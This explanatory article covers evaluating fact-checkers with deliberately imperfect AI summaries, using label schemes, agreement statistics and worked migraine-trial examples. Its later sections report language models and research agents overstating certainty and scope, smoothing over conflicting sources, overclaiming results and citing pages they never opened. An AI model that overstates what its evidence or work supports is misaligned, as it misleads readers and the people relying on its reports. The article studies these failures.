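# Testing fact-checkers with deliberately imperfect AI summaries

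## What is a deliberately imperfect summary, and what is it used to test?

A deliberately imperfect summary is a summary of a document that a language model has been instructed to write with faults. Some of its statements match the document, some go a plausible step beyond it, and some confidently assert things the document doesn't adequately support. Evaluators give the summary to the program or person meant to catch such faults and count how many are missed.

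A language model, called the generator, summarizes one or more documents, called the source. The summary consists of claims, which are statements that can each be checked separately. A checker, often also a language model, judges whether the source supports each claim. A human reviewer can take the checker's place.

To illustrate the three kinds of claim, suppose the source is a report on a four-week trial in which adults with mild insomnia took either a supplement or a placebo, and the supplement group fell asleep 11 minutes sooner on average. "In a four-week trial, people taking the supplement fell asleep about 11 minutes sooner" is a supported claim. "They were probably more alert the next day" is an unsupported inference, since the report doesn't cover alertness. "The supplement cures insomnia" is overreach. These distinctions are much less clear in real texts. The evaluator keeps a key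 with the intended label of each claim, and the checker sees only the source and the summary. The checker's instructions can be very short. *InFi-Check* (2026), a project on fine-grained fact-checking, includes a prompt for a model to compare the summary with the document and answer yes or no to whether the document fully supports the summary.

No standard published protocol uses exactly this three-part mixture. Most of what researchers know about the method comes from similar tests that plant errors in encyclopedia passages, research papers or reference texts. Evaluators sometimes call such tests adversarial, meaning that they are deliberately hard, not that anyone is attacking the summariser or hiding instructions in the source.

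### What is under test

A deliberately imperfect summary is used to test the fact-checker, not the model that generated the summary. That model erred because the evaluator told it to, so a count of its errors measures only how well it followed instructions. Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) make this distinction explicit in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*. They had language models damage good reference texts at six levels, from a harmless paraphrase at level 0 to severe fabrication at level 5, and checked whether automatic quality scores fell as the damage rose. The experiment tested the scoring methods, and the models only supplied the damaged text. They also warn about circularity, which they consider critical mainly when the same model writes the test material and judges it.

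A hallucination leaderboard uses a checker to test the models that write summaries ("hallucination" is the field's word for generated content that the source does not support). Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection, asks many models for accurate summaries of more than 7,700 articles and runs its own checker on the results. With deliberately imperfect summaries, the evaluator instead tests the checker, by comparing its results with an answer key.

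These tests often cover a whole reviewing system, not just a single checker. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted four kinds of error in research papers and ran complete AI reviewing systems over them. The errors were altered mathematics, false claims, faulty reasoning, and flaws in experimental design or analysis. The model GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of the planted errors when given a whole paper and a single prompt. It found 71.6% inside OpenAIReview, a system that goes through a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary of definitions and claims. The score depends on the reviewing system as well as the model, so it would be a mistake to quote it as a property of GPT-5.5. Presumably people's results also depend on their instructions, time and tools as well as their skill.

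### Faithful to the source, or true of the world

A claim can fail in two separate ways. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, define faithfulness as staying consistent with the source provided, and factuality as agreement with fact, where "fact" means knowledge of the world. They took the distinction from Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, who give a neat example of the two coming apart. A BBC article described how Zac Goldsmith won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. Nothing in it gave the year of the election. One model's summary placed the election in 2016, which was correct. The date is true and unfaithful: the model supplied it from somewhere other than the article. (The same summary renamed the candidate "Zac Goldwin" and had him running for Labour,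 which is neither true nor faithful.)

Conversely, a summary that copies a wrong date from its source is faithful but false. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a comparison of benchmarks for testing hallucination detectors, allows for both cases in its definitions.

Some unfaithful content is true, and the proportion probably depends a lot on who is writing and for whom. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the material that models had added from outside the article was erroneous. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, emphasized instead that much hallucinated content agrees with world knowledge and can give a reader useful background. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human-written summaries with those of five recent models on five datasets.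 On the science news dataset, the human summaries scored below the models' average when only the source counted as evidence, but their scores recovered when the researchers checked the claims against outside knowledge.

The evaluator labels each claim in a deliberately imperfect summary for faithfulness to the source, so a planted inference counts as unsupported even if it turns out to be true. A checker's general knowledge can therefore hurt as well as help, because a well-informed checker may accept an unsupported claim that it recognises as correct. Some checkers avoid this error. *LEMON* (2026), which concerns monitoring models for misbehaviour, describes a judge that flagged an accurate explanation of DNA replication because it was not in the passage. Developers can also write the standard into the checker's instructions. For example, the prompt for the clinical judge in *Verifiable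 by Construction* (2026) forbids "outside or world knowledge" and allows only the quoted passage to count as support.

Faithfulness may not be the right standard for every summary. Maynez and colleagues argued that added material is acceptable when it is factual and improves the summary, and they noted that the field had no consensus. But an evaluator has to pick one standard and tell the checker which it is. Otherwise a checker that passes the 2016 date is marked wrong for applying a different standard.

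### Why evaluators simulate errors

In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) present HaluCheck, a benchmark of about 42,000 pairs of clean and corrupted texts in English and Chinese. They decided against collecting ordinary AI summaries and labeling the mistakes, because errors that models make unprompted are relatively infrequent, appear unpredictably, vary from model to model, and are expensive to annotate.

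Vectara's figures illustrate the first problem. Its checker flagged 3.3% of the summaries by the best-scoring model. At that rate, an evaluator who wants 100 faulty summaries from that model has to go through about 3,000, and each of the 100 may contain only one bad claim. But the same checker flagged more than 10% of summaries by several leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates are only as reliable as the checker. The differences between models also matter because an evaluator may learn little from one model's errors about how a checker would handle another's.

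Hallucinations were common in 2020, when Maynez and colleagues found them in more than 70% of the one-sentence summaries they studied. Labelling them took a lot of work. The team trained annotators through two pilot studies, then collected three judgments on each of 2,500 article-summary pairs, or 7,500 judgments in all. Labelling has likely become harder since. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), on the evaluation of medical notes, describes a shift in newer models from outright fabrication towards plausible content that nobody can verify from the source. An annotator can spot an invented name quickly, but has to read the whole source to establish that a plausible remark has no basis in it.

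Perhaps the most serious obstacle for this test is that a model trying to be accurate makes errors unpredictably. An evaluator who wants to know whether a checker notices inflated certainty needs many claims with inflated certainty, and cannot get them on demand from such a model.

Planting the errors avoids all of these problems. Because Qiu and colleagues inserted each error themselves, they had a label for the whole text and the exact location of the error without a separate round of annotation. They could also produce new samples whenever they liked, which helps against leakage, where a benchmark's contents end up in a model's training data and the model can reproduce the answers. However, planted errors may differ from the ones models make unprompted.

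### Natural, semi-natural and synthetic errors

Belikova and Rykov classify test material by how its errors arose. In natural benchmarks, models do their normal task and annotators look for mistakes afterwards. RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote from retrieved documents, is one example. This material is closest to what users see, but nobody controls which errors appear or how many.

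Semi-natural benchmarks also contain genuine model mistakes, but researchers create conditions that make those mistakes likely. For PsiloQA, they asked models questions while withholding the text needed to answer them. For HaluEval-Wild, they selected real user queries that models tend to answer incorrectly. The resulting benchmarks over-represent the kinds of mistakes that these conditions provoke.

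In synthetic benchmarks, the evaluator creates errors directly, either by altering a correct text or by having a model write an incorrect one. In a typical example, *InFi-Check* changes a supported sentence saying that 2023 "should still reach" $9 billion in domestic box-office takings to say that 2023 "reached" it. This method gives the evaluator full control over the kinds and number of errors, but it can also leave artefacts that a checker might detect instead of the errors themselves.

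Deliberately imperfect summaries fall near the border between semi-natural and synthetic. On a strict reading they are synthetic, because the evaluator requests the errors by category. Belikova and Rykov class HaluEval as synthetic, and its makers also had a model write hallucinated responses, which they then filtered. But the generator writes the whole summary, without edits by the evaluator. It selects which finding to overstate and which inference to draw, and it words the faulty claims in the same style as the sound ones. In that respect, its errors are closer to semi-natural ones than a swapped date is.

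The wording of the request can determine whether a test's errors are synthetic or semi-natural. Asking for three claims that go beyond the evidence produces synthetic errors. Asking for a punchy summary for a general audience, with no mention of errors, only makes overreach likely, and any that results is semi-natural. Someone then has to find and label it, so the evaluator again has to pay for annotation.

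When a person or a script changes "should still reach" to "reached", the evaluator knows exactly where the error is and what kind it is. This is less certain when a generator writes a summary from scratch. A claim meant as overreach may turn out to be defensible, and a claim meant as supported may contain an error the evaluator didn't request. Someone still has to check that the claims match their intended labels, because those labels only record what the evaluator asked for.

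### Why a mixture

A simpler test, with one obvious falsehood in an otherwise accurate summary, would soon stop separating good checkers from mediocre ones, because checkers tend to do well on glaring errors. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) reports a similar pattern for errors in scientific data that software has extracted from papers. Its combined detection methods caught every planted error of unit or scale, but only 68% of hallucinated values and 55% of values that belonged to a similar material, because those numbers looked reasonable. These are data records and not sentences, so the percentages don't transfer to summaries, but the pattern seems likely to.

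Two papers offer more direct evidence about text. *PrefixNLI* (2025) reviewed a detector's mistakes by hand and found that it kept missing claims that were "inferred but not explicitly supported", slight changes of detail, and loosely grounded general statements. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) has an overgeneralisation category for responses that stay connected to the source but shift the strength, scope or certainty of what it establishes, often without inventing any fact. The unsupported inferences and overreach in a deliberately imperfect summary are meant to be errors of these kinds.

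Subtler errors aren't always harder to detect, however. In the text half of HaluCheck, where models judged passages against general knowledge with no source to consult, they recognised on average 87.5% of the texts with obvious errors, 76.7% of those with moderate errors and 81.6% of those with subtle ones. One possible reason is that a "subtle" text can contain several errors. An example from Qiu and colleagues, about a popular song, has five small substitutions and an invented magazine citation, which gives a checker six chances to detect an error. A verdict on the whole text doesn't show which of the six it detected.

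Judging claim by claim avoids this and makes a mixed summary more informative. For example, a summary might contain ten claims, of which six are supported, two are unsupported inferences and two are overreach. One checker flags all ten claims, and another flags only the two that overreach. If asked only whether the summary contains a fault, both answer correctly. Judged claim by claim, the first checker has perfect recall (it flags every faulty claim) but a false alarm rate of 100%, since it also flags every supported claim. The second raises no false alarms but misses both unsupported inferences. An evaluator could act on the second result, for instance by rewriting the checker's instructions to cover additions as well as exaggerations. The clinical judge in *Verifiable by Construction* similarly distinguishes a claim that overstates a point in the quoted passage from one that adds a new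 point. Belikova and Rykov note more generally that labelling output only as hallucinated or not hallucinated does not distinguish between contradictions, unsupported additions and invalid inferences.

A summary with a single falsehood can also reveal false alarms, because its other claims are supported. But those claims are easy to recognize as supported when nothing around them is borderline. In a mixed summary, a properly hedged finding may appear next to an exaggerated version of a similar finding, and the checker has to read the wording closely to tell them apart. False alarms also matter in practice. When Nguyen and colleagues opened OpenAIReview to the public and collected feedback on 1,360 reviews, most of the complaints were about false positives and nitpicks.

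## How are supported claims, inferences and overreach told apart?

Telling these claims apart means asking two questions. The first is whether the source states the point, entails it, merely suggests it, omits it or contradicts it. The second is whether the summary makes the point more confidently or more broadly than the source does. A summary can go wrong on either count alone, by adding a cautiously worded point that isn't in the source or by exaggerating one that is.

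Suppose the source is a report on a 12-week trial of a migraine drug in 120 adults, who took either the drug or a placebo at random. The drug group averaged 2.1 fewer migraine days a month than the placebo group, and the authors ask for longer trials. A summary of the report might contain any of these claims:

| The source... | Cautious wording | Confident wording |
|---|---|---|
| states the point | "In a 12-week trial, the drug group averaged 2.1 fewer migraine days a month than the placebo group." *Supported claim* | "The drug prevents migraine." *Overreach* |
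| entails the point | "Over the whole trial, the difference came to about six days." *Supported claim* | "The drug spares patients about 25 migraine days a year." *Overreach* |
| suggests the point | "Patients may have missed fewer days of work." *Unsupported inference* | "Patients missed fewer days of work." *Unsupported inference* |
| doesn't cover the point | "The drug may be cheaper than its rivals." *Baseless guess* | "The drug is cheaper than its rivals." *Overreach* |
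| contradicts the point | "The drug group may have had more migraine days." *Contradiction* | "The drug group had more migraine days." *Contradiction* |

"Cautious" here means cautious relative to the source. "The trial enrolled 120 adults" needs no hedge because the report is just as definite. The figure of 25 days a year is correct arithmetic (2.1 times 12), but it holds only if a 12-week effect lasts a year, and the authors want longer trials to find out whether it does.

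The two claims about work get the same label because the report contains nothing about work, and adding "may" makes the inference safer without making it supported. Here, a plausible next step counts as an inference however the summary words it, and overreach means a claim that exaggerates a point in the source or has no basis in it. An evaluator could reasonably call the version without "may" overreach, since it is confident without adequate grounds, but has to decide where to draw the line before anyone starts labelling. It's also worth recording the wording of each inference separately.

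Telling entailment from suggestion also requires a rule, because almost every entailment relies on some background knowledge. *HalluTree* (Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues, 2025) offers a usable one. Its checker may use arithmetic, the calendar, definitions and elementary geography, but not facts about the source's subject that the source leaves out. In the paper's example, a text that dates the first synthesis of aspirin to 1897 supports the claim that it happened over a century ago. Under this rule, the source entails the six-day figure, because deriving it only requires knowing how long a month is. The source doesn't entail the claim about work, which depends on whether the participants had jobs, whether their migraines fell on working days, and whether they used to stay at home with a migraine.

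### How small changes move a claim

A writer can turn the supported claim in the top row of the grid into overreach by changing its scope, certainty, causal strength or tense, often with only a word or two.

Inflated scope is the simplest kind of overreach. "People with migraine have 2.1 fewer migraine days a month on the drug" extends a result from 120 adults to everyone with the condition, including children. Under the rule for the clinical judge in *Verifiable by Construction*, a claim inflates scope only if the quoted passage gives a narrower group and the claim widens it, as in "the drug works for everyone." If the claim substitutes a different group, as in "the drug works for children," the judge must label it an unsupported addition.

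A summary can make a finding sound more certain through its choice of verb, as in "the trial proved that the drug works", or by leaving something out. If it reports the 2.1 days accurately but drops the request for longer trials, the finding looks more settled than its authors think it is. The annotation rubric in *StatefulDiscovery* (2026), a project on AI systems that form scientific claims from data, penalises both claims that overstate the evidence and claims that ignore important negative or nonsignificant results. Omissions are hard to catch with a claim-by-claim test because there may be no false sentence to flag.

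Causal wording is sometimes justified. Because the trial assigned the drug at random, "the drug reduced migraine days in this trial" is a fair reading. But suppose participants with fewer migraine days also slept better. Writing that "having fewer migraines improved their sleep" would treat this association as cause and effect, when better sleep might equally have reduced the migraines.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies this idea to 186 claims from 50 papers about the internal workings of AI models. Annotators assigned each claim two levels of causal strength, one for what the method could establish and one for what the wording asserted, and marked a potential gap where the second was higher. The gaps are only "potential" because researchers may use a verb such as "encodes" by convention, without meaning to make a causal claim. The annotators were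 also less confident in their labels when the gaps were larger. Someone labelling a medical summary has the same difficulty with verbs like "helps" and "works".

Changes of tense are easy to miss. "The drug group had fewer migraine days" reports a past result. "Patients on the drug have fewer migraine days" states a general rule, and "patients will have fewer migraine days" is an unqualified prediction.

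Weakening an overreaching claim can turn it into a supported one. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) represents a scientific claim as Claim(*h*, *s*, *b*, *m*), where *h* is the hypothesis, *s* the strength of the claim, *b* the boundary within which it applies, and *m* its modal status, such as "possible" or "demonstrated". Calibrating a claim means weakening one or more of these until the evidence supports it. For example, "The drug prevents migraine" becomes acceptable when changed to "The drug reduced migraine in adults, over 12 weeks". The claim about missed work can't be repaired this way. It would need either data on work or a different hypothesis.

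"The drug prevents migraine" changes several things at once, so it is a poor test of which kind of exaggeration a checker misses. In *Verifiable by Construction*, the judge handles such overlaps by considering causal upgrades, then scope, then strength, and choosing the first that fits. This gives every claim a single label, but it presumably undercounts inflated strength, because any claim that also inflates scope gets a different label. Evaluators can avoid this problem by planting claims that each differ from a supported claim in only one respect.

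### What a yes-or-no label loses

A checker that only decides whether the source supports a claim gives the same answer for the inference "patients may have missed fewer days of work" and the exaggeration "the drug prevents migraine". The inference is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a patient who believes the exaggeration might stop taking another medicine. The two also need different corrections. An editor can delete the inference or make clear whose it is, but should replace the exaggeration with the true finding it overstates.

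Adding more labels doesn't help unless one of them concerns wording. *SemanticCite* (2025), a system for verifying citations, labels claims "supported", "unsupported" or "uncertain", with a fourth label between the first two for claims that lack some nuance. In one of its examples, the claim that vitamin D "prevents all cases of osteoporosis" cites a source that describes effectiveness varying by age, dosage and baseline deficiency. *SemanticCite* labels this claim "uncertain", on the grounds that a broad claim and a nuanced source create ambiguity. That label is wrong because the source plainly doesn't support "all cases", but the scheme has no label for exaggeration.

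*RIGOURATE* (2026) measures only exaggeration. It defines overclaiming as wording that amplifies a claim beyond the paper's own evidence, and scores it on a scale that starts at 0.0, meaning none. A scale can reflect that "greatly reduces" is a smaller exaggeration than "prevents". However, an evaluator can't tell from an exaggeration score alone whether a claim inflates a finding or introduces a new one.

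### How published label schemes compare

Researchers have drawn these lines in different places, sometimes under similar names. Oomen and colleagues' system splits a summary into subclaims and sets aside opinions and general knowledge as unverifiable. It sorts the rest into extractive subclaims, which explicit passages in the source support or refute, and inferential ones, which take reasoning to check. "Inferential" here describes how a claim is checked, not whether it is sound, so an inferential claim can be fully supported, as the aspirin claim is. The inferential share of checkable subclaims was 2.1% in one collection of news summaries, 49.6% in another and 58% in a set of claims from Wikipedia.

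After sorting, the system still gives each subclaim a yes or a no. It may also be lenient about plausible inferences, because its prompt for inferential subclaims includes instructions not to be pedantic and to reject only what is clearly refutable. A checker with those instructions might well accept the claim about missed work.

*TofuEval* (2024), a benchmark of dialogue summaries by Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, also has a binary label for each sentence, but adds a written explanation and a type for each error. Several types are about wording. "Stating opinion as fact" covers a sentence that presents someone's opinion without a qualifier such as "might" or "probably". An example would be writing that the drug will replace older treatments when an investigator said only that it could. "Nuanced meaning shift" covers paraphrases that change the sense slightly, such as replacing "make a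 recommendation" with "make a request". For the migraine report, a good test of this type would be to change "fewer migraine days" to "fewer migraines" in the summary. An attack can last more than one day, so the number of days could fall because attacks got shorter, even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

The scheme with the most explicit place for reasonable inferences comes from outside summarization. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave twelve models three facts about an invented user and asked them to write things like a dating profile or a description of the user's home. Their benchmark, MirageBench, sorts the resulting claims about the user into four classes:

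- Grounded claims restate the facts. A user who enjoyed going rock climbing last weekend "enjoys rock climbing".
- Reasonable claims go one common-sense step further. A user still watching anime at 4am "might be a night owl".
- Stereotype claims rely on a group the user belongs to. A software engineer's apartment "has a modern and functional design".
- Fabricated claims have no basis in the facts. A climber with a cat is "looking to meet someone who shares your passion for adventure".

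Sun and colleagues count stereotype and fabricated claims as "over-inference", which made up 41.6% of claims on average, and accept reasonable inferences. In a faithfulness test with planted claims, the checker should flag reasonable inferences too. The stereotype class is also useful for testing summaries. "Most of the participants were women" would probably be true of a migraine trial, since migraine is more common in women, but the claim comes from general knowledge of migraine patients, not from the report. Planting a claim like this tests whether a checker treats "probably true" as "supported". The four classes don't cover exaggeration, because they sort claims by distance from the evidence and not by strength of wording.

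*AgenticFinBench* (2026), from NashNova Research, separates missing support from falsehood by auditing answers to financial questions in two stages. An auditor first marks a claim as grounded or ungrounded, depending on whether the agent's own record of retrieved text, tool outputs and calculations supports it. The auditor then looks for outside evidence and marks the claim as verified, refuted or unverified. Only a claim that is both ungrounded and refuted counts as a hallucination. A wrong figure that the agent copied from a faulty tool counts as grounded, although it can still lower the answer's quality score.

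If every ungrounded claim counted as a hallucination, between 43% and 91% of the flags would be false alarms, since outside evidence verified those claims. That is a strong argument for two stages when the user wants to know what is true, but in a test of faithfulness the same flags would be correct. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), which tests models' descriptions of places, makes a similar division. It classifies claims by both origin and correctness, with a separate category, "recall", for correct knowledge from outside the brief.

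The judge prompt in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) is probably the closest match to the migraine grid. It is used to check claims from computer science papers against a sheet of the papers' results. Its labels are supported, overstated, contradicted, interpretation and not covered. A claim counts as supported only "at the strength and scope the authors state", so one definition covers both questions. "Interpretation" is for claims that explain a result or judge its importance when the results neither confirm nor refute them.

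Applied to two of the migraine claims, the schemes would probably give these labels:

| Scheme | "Patients missed fewer days of work" | "The drug prevents migraine" |
|---|---|---|
| Oomen and colleagues | Inferential, then yes or no | Inferential, then yes or no |
| *TofuEval* | Extrinsic information | Nuanced meaning shift |
| Sun and colleagues | Reasonable | No clear place |
| *AgenticFinBench* | Ungrounded, then depends on outside evidence | Ungrounded, then depends on outside evidence |
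| *Verifiable by Construction* | Unsupported addition | Scope inflation |
| *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* | Not covered | Overstated |

The last two schemes separate the claims most clearly, but both schemes would give "the drug is cheaper than its rivals" the same label as the claim about work. Only MirageBench distinguishes a plausible addition from a baseless one, so an evaluator who wants all three categories has to combine ideas from different schemes.

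### How far people agree

Clear definitions are of limited use if two careful readers apply them differently. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Sun and colleagues had a human annotator label 400 of the claims that their AI judge had already labelled, 100 from each of its four classes. The annotator couldn't see the judge's labels and chose the same one 89.75% of the time. Chance agreement was 25%, so kappa was (0.8975 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.863. This is high, but it compares one model with one person and doesn't show whether two people would agree. The judge was least reliable on the class closest to an unsupported inference, which it called reasonable. The annotator confirmed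 only 79 of those 100 claims and considered nine of the other 21 fabricated, but confirmed 99 of the 100 that the judge had called grounded.

High agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels either. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) collected 96 summaries of amateur short stories, written by GPT and Claude models of the time. Three annotators labelled every sentence and reached a kappa of 0.85, which most projects would take as proof of good labels. Three of the researchers then read the summaries as experts and settled their differences by discussion, and a new group of annotators assessed possible errors that GPT-4 had suggested. After merging the results and removing false alarms, the researchers found 60 unfaithful summaries, of which the original annotators had caught 35.

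Some of the errors they missed were obvious once someone pointed them out, according to Subbiah and colleagues. One summary describes a narrator who dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day, but in the story he lures a woman over to kill her and eat her heart. The experts weren't reliable on their own either. They initially agreed on only 46% of the labels and missed 11 unfaithful summaries that the annotators had caught.

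The kappas of 0.863 and 0.85 are almost identical, but Subbiah and colleagues also went back and looked for errors that everyone had missed, which Sun and colleagues didn't do. The human and the judge in MirageBench could miss the same errors, and kappa wouldn't reveal it.

Still, there are good reasons to expect fewer missed errors in MirageBench than in *STORYSUMM*. MirageBench's annotator saw one claim at a time and had three short facts to check it against. *STORYSUMM*'s annotators had to find the errors in a fluent paragraph by checking it against a story. The stories averaged 767 words, and a twist at the end can change the meaning of everything before it. The kind of claim also matters. *AgenticFinBench*'s financial experts worked with long records and still reached kappas of 0.86 on whether a claim was grounded and 0.81 on whether it was true. But they judged single checkable facts,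 because the researchers had excluded predictions, opinions and recommendations.

Overreach is likely to be harder to agree on, because it is a matter of degree. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on real scientific requests, three judges each decided whether an agent had overclaimed. At least one judge thought so in 54.4% of runs, but all three did in only 12.9%. These judges had to compare an agent's claims with the work it had done, which is harder than comparing a summary with a report. Even so, if an evaluator used only one judge to label overreach, the labels would depend heavily on the choice of judge.

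Careful readers sometimes disagree because a claim has two readings. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, propose a third label for summaries with more than one correct interpretation, where one is faithful to the source and another isn't. In one of their examples, an article reports that a boy's parents rescued him from a pit, and the summary adds that they "jumped in". Readers can differ over whether this is a natural way to describe the rescue or an invented detail.

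Professional linguists applied the label to 770 sentences from meeting summaries, and two experts reviewed every decision. They found 131 ambiguous sentences (17%), and 29% of those involved implicit reasoning like the parents' jump. Agreement on whether a sentence was ambiguous had a kappa of about 0.73, so people also disagree somewhat about what is ambiguous. When Koupaee and colleagues removed the ambiguous sentences, automatic checkers agreed better with the human labels.

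In a test with planted claims, it seems better to keep the claims on which careful readers disagree and score them separately, so that a checker neither gains nor loses credit for them. Many of the inferences such a test is meant to cover are ambiguous in this way, and removing them would make the test easier.

### Do readers want inferences?

Inferences labelled "unsupported" are often acceptable. A doctor who reads about 2.1 fewer migraine days wants to know what this means for patients, and a summary that only repeats figures leaves the doctor to work it out. Published schemes allow for this. Subbiah and colleagues told annotators to ignore commentary on a story's themes, and FaithBench, one of the datasets in *SHAM-Bench*, has a "benign" label as well as "questionable" and "unwanted". Sun and colleagues argue that eliminating over-inference from personalized writing would mean eliminating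 personalization. Some of their tasks are almost impossible without it. A model can't describe a home it knows nothing about without inventing something, and 57.8% of the claims in those descriptions were over-inference, compared with 27% when the task was to choose a birthday gift.

A summary can include inferences as long as it marks them as inferences. Sun and colleagues recommend tagging stored facts about users to show whether the user stated them, the model inferred them from evidence, or the model generated them without evidence. In a summary, the word "may" is not enough to mark an inference. "Patients may have missed fewer days of work" does not show whether the suggestion comes from the trial report or the summariser. If the summariser instead writes "The trial did not measure missed work, but fewer migraine days could mean fewer absences", the reader can see what the report lacks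 and where the guess begins.

Some evidence suggests that models can tell stated claims from inferred ones when asked. When Sun and colleagues had the models list their inferences and say which were stated and which inferred, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of them incorrect. The same models had over-inferred 35% to 49% of their claims in the writing tasks. Part of the improvement surely comes from the change of task, since listing inferences is easier than writing a convincing letter of recommendation. The researchers also didn't test whether tags would improve the finished writing.

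## Why do ordinary AI summaries often sound surer than their sources?

Language models asked for an accurate summary often leave out hedges, words such as "may" or "in this trial" that limit how certain or general a claim is. Experiments show that models do this more when asked to write like a journalist, and that agents writing research reports overstate less when they have the full text of the documents they cite. Shortening a text probably removes hedges too. Several researchers suspect that training rewards models for sounding confident, but the evidence is indirect.

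### How often summaries get surer or broader

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested five models on single sentences, where a model has little room to add or omit content. The models paraphrased 397 findings from scientific papers and also rewrote them as a New York Times journalist would. They also paraphrased 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports and rewrote them in simpler language. In one of the scientific findings, the happiness of having a child "may be strongest" the first time. Gemini's paraphrase changed this to "is strongest."

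Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, compared each rewrite with its original without knowing which was which. It rated which text stated its main finding more confidently, on a five-point scale from "clearly A" to "clearly B". It judged every pair twice, once in each order, and the researchers counted a tie if the two verdicts favored different texts. They compared the texts directly instead of scoring each one and subtracting, because existing tools' scores hardly change when a fairly confident sentence becomes more confident. One tool gave 0.997 out of 1 to a sentence saying that findings "suggested" something, and 0.999 to a version saying that they "strongly support" it.

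People find these comparisons hard. When 129 people judged a total of 240 pairs, their agreement was only about 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. The model's verdicts correlated better with the average human verdict (0.47) than a typical individual's did (0.34). That makes the model a reasonable substitute for one human reader, but its verdict on any single pair is weak evidence.

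Depending on the model, 37.5% to 64% of the scientific paraphrases, 44% to 75% of the news rewrites and 12.5% to 38% of the X-ray sentences differed in certainty from the original. Three of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 raised and lowered certainty about equally often in the scientific sentences, and Llama lowered it more often than it raised it in the X-ray sentences.

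The 75% includes slight changes in both directions. If only clear changes count, the range for news rewrites falls to 4–16%. So most changes are small, which is presumably why people disagree about them.

Small changes can accumulate, though. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output repeatedly. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the X-ray sentences sound more certain after one round and 40% after five. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". The scientific sentences changed mostly in the first round, perhaps because they had fewer hedges to lose. They contain about a third as many per 100 words as the X-ray sentences.

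The tilt toward greater certainty was stronger in whole documents than in single sentences. When the models paraphrased or summarised 500 abstracts, 15% to 25% of the claims changed in certainty, and increases outnumbered decreases by a ratio of between 3 to 1 and 11 to 1. These results are preliminary because the researchers checked the judge against people only for single sentences, not for whole documents.

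A summary can also become broader without sounding any surer. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they summarised. The models, which included ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are old by now, as the last tests were in March 2025. The researchers looked for results about particular participants that became statements about a whole category of people, past results that became present-tense rules, and descriptions that became recommendations. For example, one trial found that weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In Llama 3.3's summary, the drug "is an effective and safe treatment option" for them.

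Overall, the summaries had about twice the odds of containing a generalised conclusion as the abstracts, but models varied widely. Simply asked to summarise 100 medical abstracts, Llama 3.3 introduced a generalised conclusion absent from the original in 71 cases, ChatGPT-4o in 48 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 14. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the models with experts who summarise full articles for doctors in NEJM Journal Watch. The models' summaries had almost five times the odds of generalising as the experts' summaries.

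None of the Claude models' summaries in that study differed significantly in scope from the original abstracts. Yet in the 2026 study, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty in 75% of its news rewrites, almost the highest rate of the five models. Good results on scope may not predict good results on certainty, or hold for later models.

### Reports that smooth over disagreement

A report that draws on many documents can mislead even if every claim has a source. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, use "smoothing" for conclusions that are more decisive than the cited documents as a whole allow. In one report, GPT-5.6 Luna concluded that token-based image models looked more promising than diffusion-based ones. Some of the papers it cited supported this, but others showed diffusion or hybrid models scaling better.

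Their method, SmoothScore, begins by extracting a report's main conclusions. For each conclusion, a "support agent" searches the cited documents for evidence in its favour, and a "skeptic agent" searches the same documents for evidence that contradicts or limits it. The program sorts all of this by topic, so that findings on the same point are next to each other. GPT-5 then scores the claim by how much rewriting it would need:

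- 1: none
- 2: an added caveat
- 3: a change to its scope, certainty or comparison
- 4: a much narrower or openly mixed conclusion
- 5: a different conclusion

Singha Roy and colleagues treat a score of 3 or more as a material overstatement. They tested seven systems on four sets of research questions, and the ranges below show each system's lowest and highest results across those sets. The last column concerns one proposed cause, that agents don't read what they cite.

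| System | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or 5 | Cited pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 2–4% | 9–19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 1–3% | 16–30% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–9% | 0.2–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% | 1–4% |
| DR Tulu | 59–69% | 7–13% | 0–0.5% |
| QUEST | 55–73% | 12–23% | 29–74% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 23–35% | Unknown |

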